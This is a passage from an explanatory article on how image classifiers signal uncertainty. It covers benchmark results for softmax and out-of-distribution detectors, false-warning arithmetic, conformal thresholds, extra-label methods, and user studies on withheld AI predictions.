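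Jaeger and colleagues made the broadest comparison in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They tested detectors from several fields on familiar, shifted and unknown-class images, and calculated the error rate among the guesses a system would show, averaged over all possible thresholds. For a vision transformer, the results were:

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories, familiar subtypes | 0.2% | 0.5% |
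| Broad categories, new subtypes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with near unknown classes (CIFAR-100) | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with far unknown classes (Tiny-ImageNet) | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with far unknown classes (house numbers) | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Wildlife cameras with unknown classes | 26.7% | 36.0% |

No method from the literature beat the two softmax baselines (the ordinary softmax score and a version averaged over dropout runs) across the whole range. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors did best mainly on unknown classes far from the training classes, and not always there, as the house-number results show.

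Some earlier studies may have underestimated how well the softmax score separates right guesses from wrong ones, because of rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a score extremely close to 1 becomes exactly 1, so the most confident guesses can't be ranked against each other. This happened to 82% of the transformer's scores on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the chance of ranking a right guess above a wrong one from 86% to 95%.

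Later work mostly supports the main finding. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested 22 scores with the same protocol. Softmax-type scores were again best at catching wrong guesses on familiar images. For unknown classes, the best type of score depended on the network and on how different the classes were from the familiar ones. The paper also used the geometry of a network's features to predict which scores would perform well. This worked between two related convolutional designs, but on 47 ImageNet models the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

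The softmax score can fail on shifted images even when it is the best available signal. Lehmann and colleagues tried withholding the least confident 10% of predictions on satellite images. As image corruption increased, the resulting gain in accuracy fell to zero. For the most overconfident encoders it became negative, because the withheld predictions were right more often than the rest.

Selective prediction depends on the order of the confidence scores, so recalibration doesn't help a system decide when to withhold its list. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling greatly reduced the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 but didn't help choose which guesses to withhold. Ensembles did help, because averaging several networks changes which images rank as most certain.

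### How many warnings would be right?

Even a good detector can give mostly false warnings if unknown objects are rare. Suppose that 2% of uploads belong to unknown classes, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of images from known classes. Out of 10,000 uploads:

| | Unknown class | Known class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
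| All uploads | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 warnings are right, or 27%. Catching every unknown object would raise that share only to 29%, because most of the errors come from the much larger group of known objects. Cutting false alarms to 1% would raise the share to 65% if the detector still caught 90% of unknown objects, but a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer.

Only 25% of warnings would be right at the miss rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues found on NINCO, and 12.5% at the rate they found on Fi-ImageNet-1k. If 20% of uploads were of unknown classes, 82% of the original detector's warnings would be right. The same detector could therefore suit an app that receives many photographs of unknown classes but annoy users of an app that receives few.

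The wording of the warning also matters. "This may not be anything the app knows" is false for all 490 known objects. But if the first guess is wrong for half of them, "the first guess may be wrong" is right in 425 of the 670 cases, or 63%.

### Setting the threshold

Developers can choose a confidence threshold that guarantees a certain accuracy among the guesses shown. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a procedure that uses labelled images held out from training. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the errors among the images that pass and calculates a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. If 30 of 500 guesses are wrong, the observed error rate is 6%, but the 95% upper limit is about 8%. The developer then chooses a threshold that keeps this limit below the target error rate.

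The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same population, so it can fail for the same reason as calibration. In the fog example, the network's confidence was 98% on every clear photograph (90% right) and 95% on every foggy one (60% right). Suppose a developer has only clear photographs and wants at least 85% of the displayed guesses to be right. Thresholds of 90% and 96% both meet that target, and the developer can't use the clear photographs to choose between them because both thresholds display every guess. In fog, the 90% threshold would display every guess, including the 40% that are wrong, while the 96% threshold would withhold them all, including the 60% that are right.

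### "None of these" and broader categories

Softmax can't reject every class, but a developer could add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples of "other". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to score all classes equally on a collection of unrelated images. In their test, this improved detection of most unknown classes but reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

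Models such as CLIP can use extra names without further training. In the NegLabel method, the developer adds names that aren't on the official list, and the system calculates the official names' share of the total score. In the earlier CLIP example, "wolf" had a similarity of 0.30 and got 84% of the total, ahead of "husky" and "coyote". If the picture shows a jackal and the developer adds "jackal", which has a similarity of 0.32, the three official names together get only 14%, and the system can answer "none of these".

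This works if the right name is among the extra ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several vocabularies with eight models on Fi-ImageNet-1k:

| Extra names | Average share missed |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike ImageNet's classes | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the classes, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the pictures | 13.8% |

The last row shows that these models can usually recognise a picture as something else if they have the right name to compare it with. It isn't a usable detector, because it requires knowing the answers. Names of close relatives worked much better than words chosen for being different, because a picture that looks like a wolf is more likely to show a jackal than a teapot.

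A broader category could help with these near misses. Suppose a classifier gives a dog of an unknown breed 35% for "husky", 30% for "malamute", 20% for "Samoyed" and 15% for "wolf". All three breed names are wrong, but their scores add up to 85% for "dog", which is right. More than half of the pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k show a close relative of the class in their original label, such as another breed or a related species, so a broader name would often be correct.

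Broader names don't make the percentages trustworthy, however. The sum can still be miscalibrated, and the classifier can still confidently mistake an object for one of an entirely different kind. For the cat with elephant skin, the broader answer would be "elephant". The broad-category classifier in FD-Shifts also made far more mistakes on new subtypes than on familiar ones.

### How people respond to a withheld answer

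Withholding a list can also remove useful help. On corrupted pictures that were easy for the classifier, seeing its top prediction more than doubled people's accuracy, although on some hard pictures people did better without a list. Whether withholding helps depends on how well people do alone and on whether getting no list changes their judgement.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had been too uncertain to decide on any of the 80 pictures, and the researchers chose them so that its guess was right for half. Each picture came with one of four messages:

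| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the averages in the paper.)

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made them concentrate harder. When people saw only the guess, a correct one raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. These results favour hiding uncertain guesses, but the task was a yes-or-no question, where a guess can contribute much less than in a choice among 1,000 names.

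Hiding only part of an answer may have a different effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays. An AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. In one group, it replaced potentially harmful scores with the message "the model defers to you". For the conditions it scored badly, the results were:

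| Display | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Users of a list could make the same mistake if a system hid only the doubtful names.

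The test was also more favorable to withholding than real use would be. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the system withheld every wrong score and only a few right ones, a level of accuracy that no detector approaches on shifted images.

In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), people rated a system that gave no label for ambiguous items as just as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a label. Experience may also help people interpret a withheld answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, withholding raised the rate of missed treatments by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the reason.
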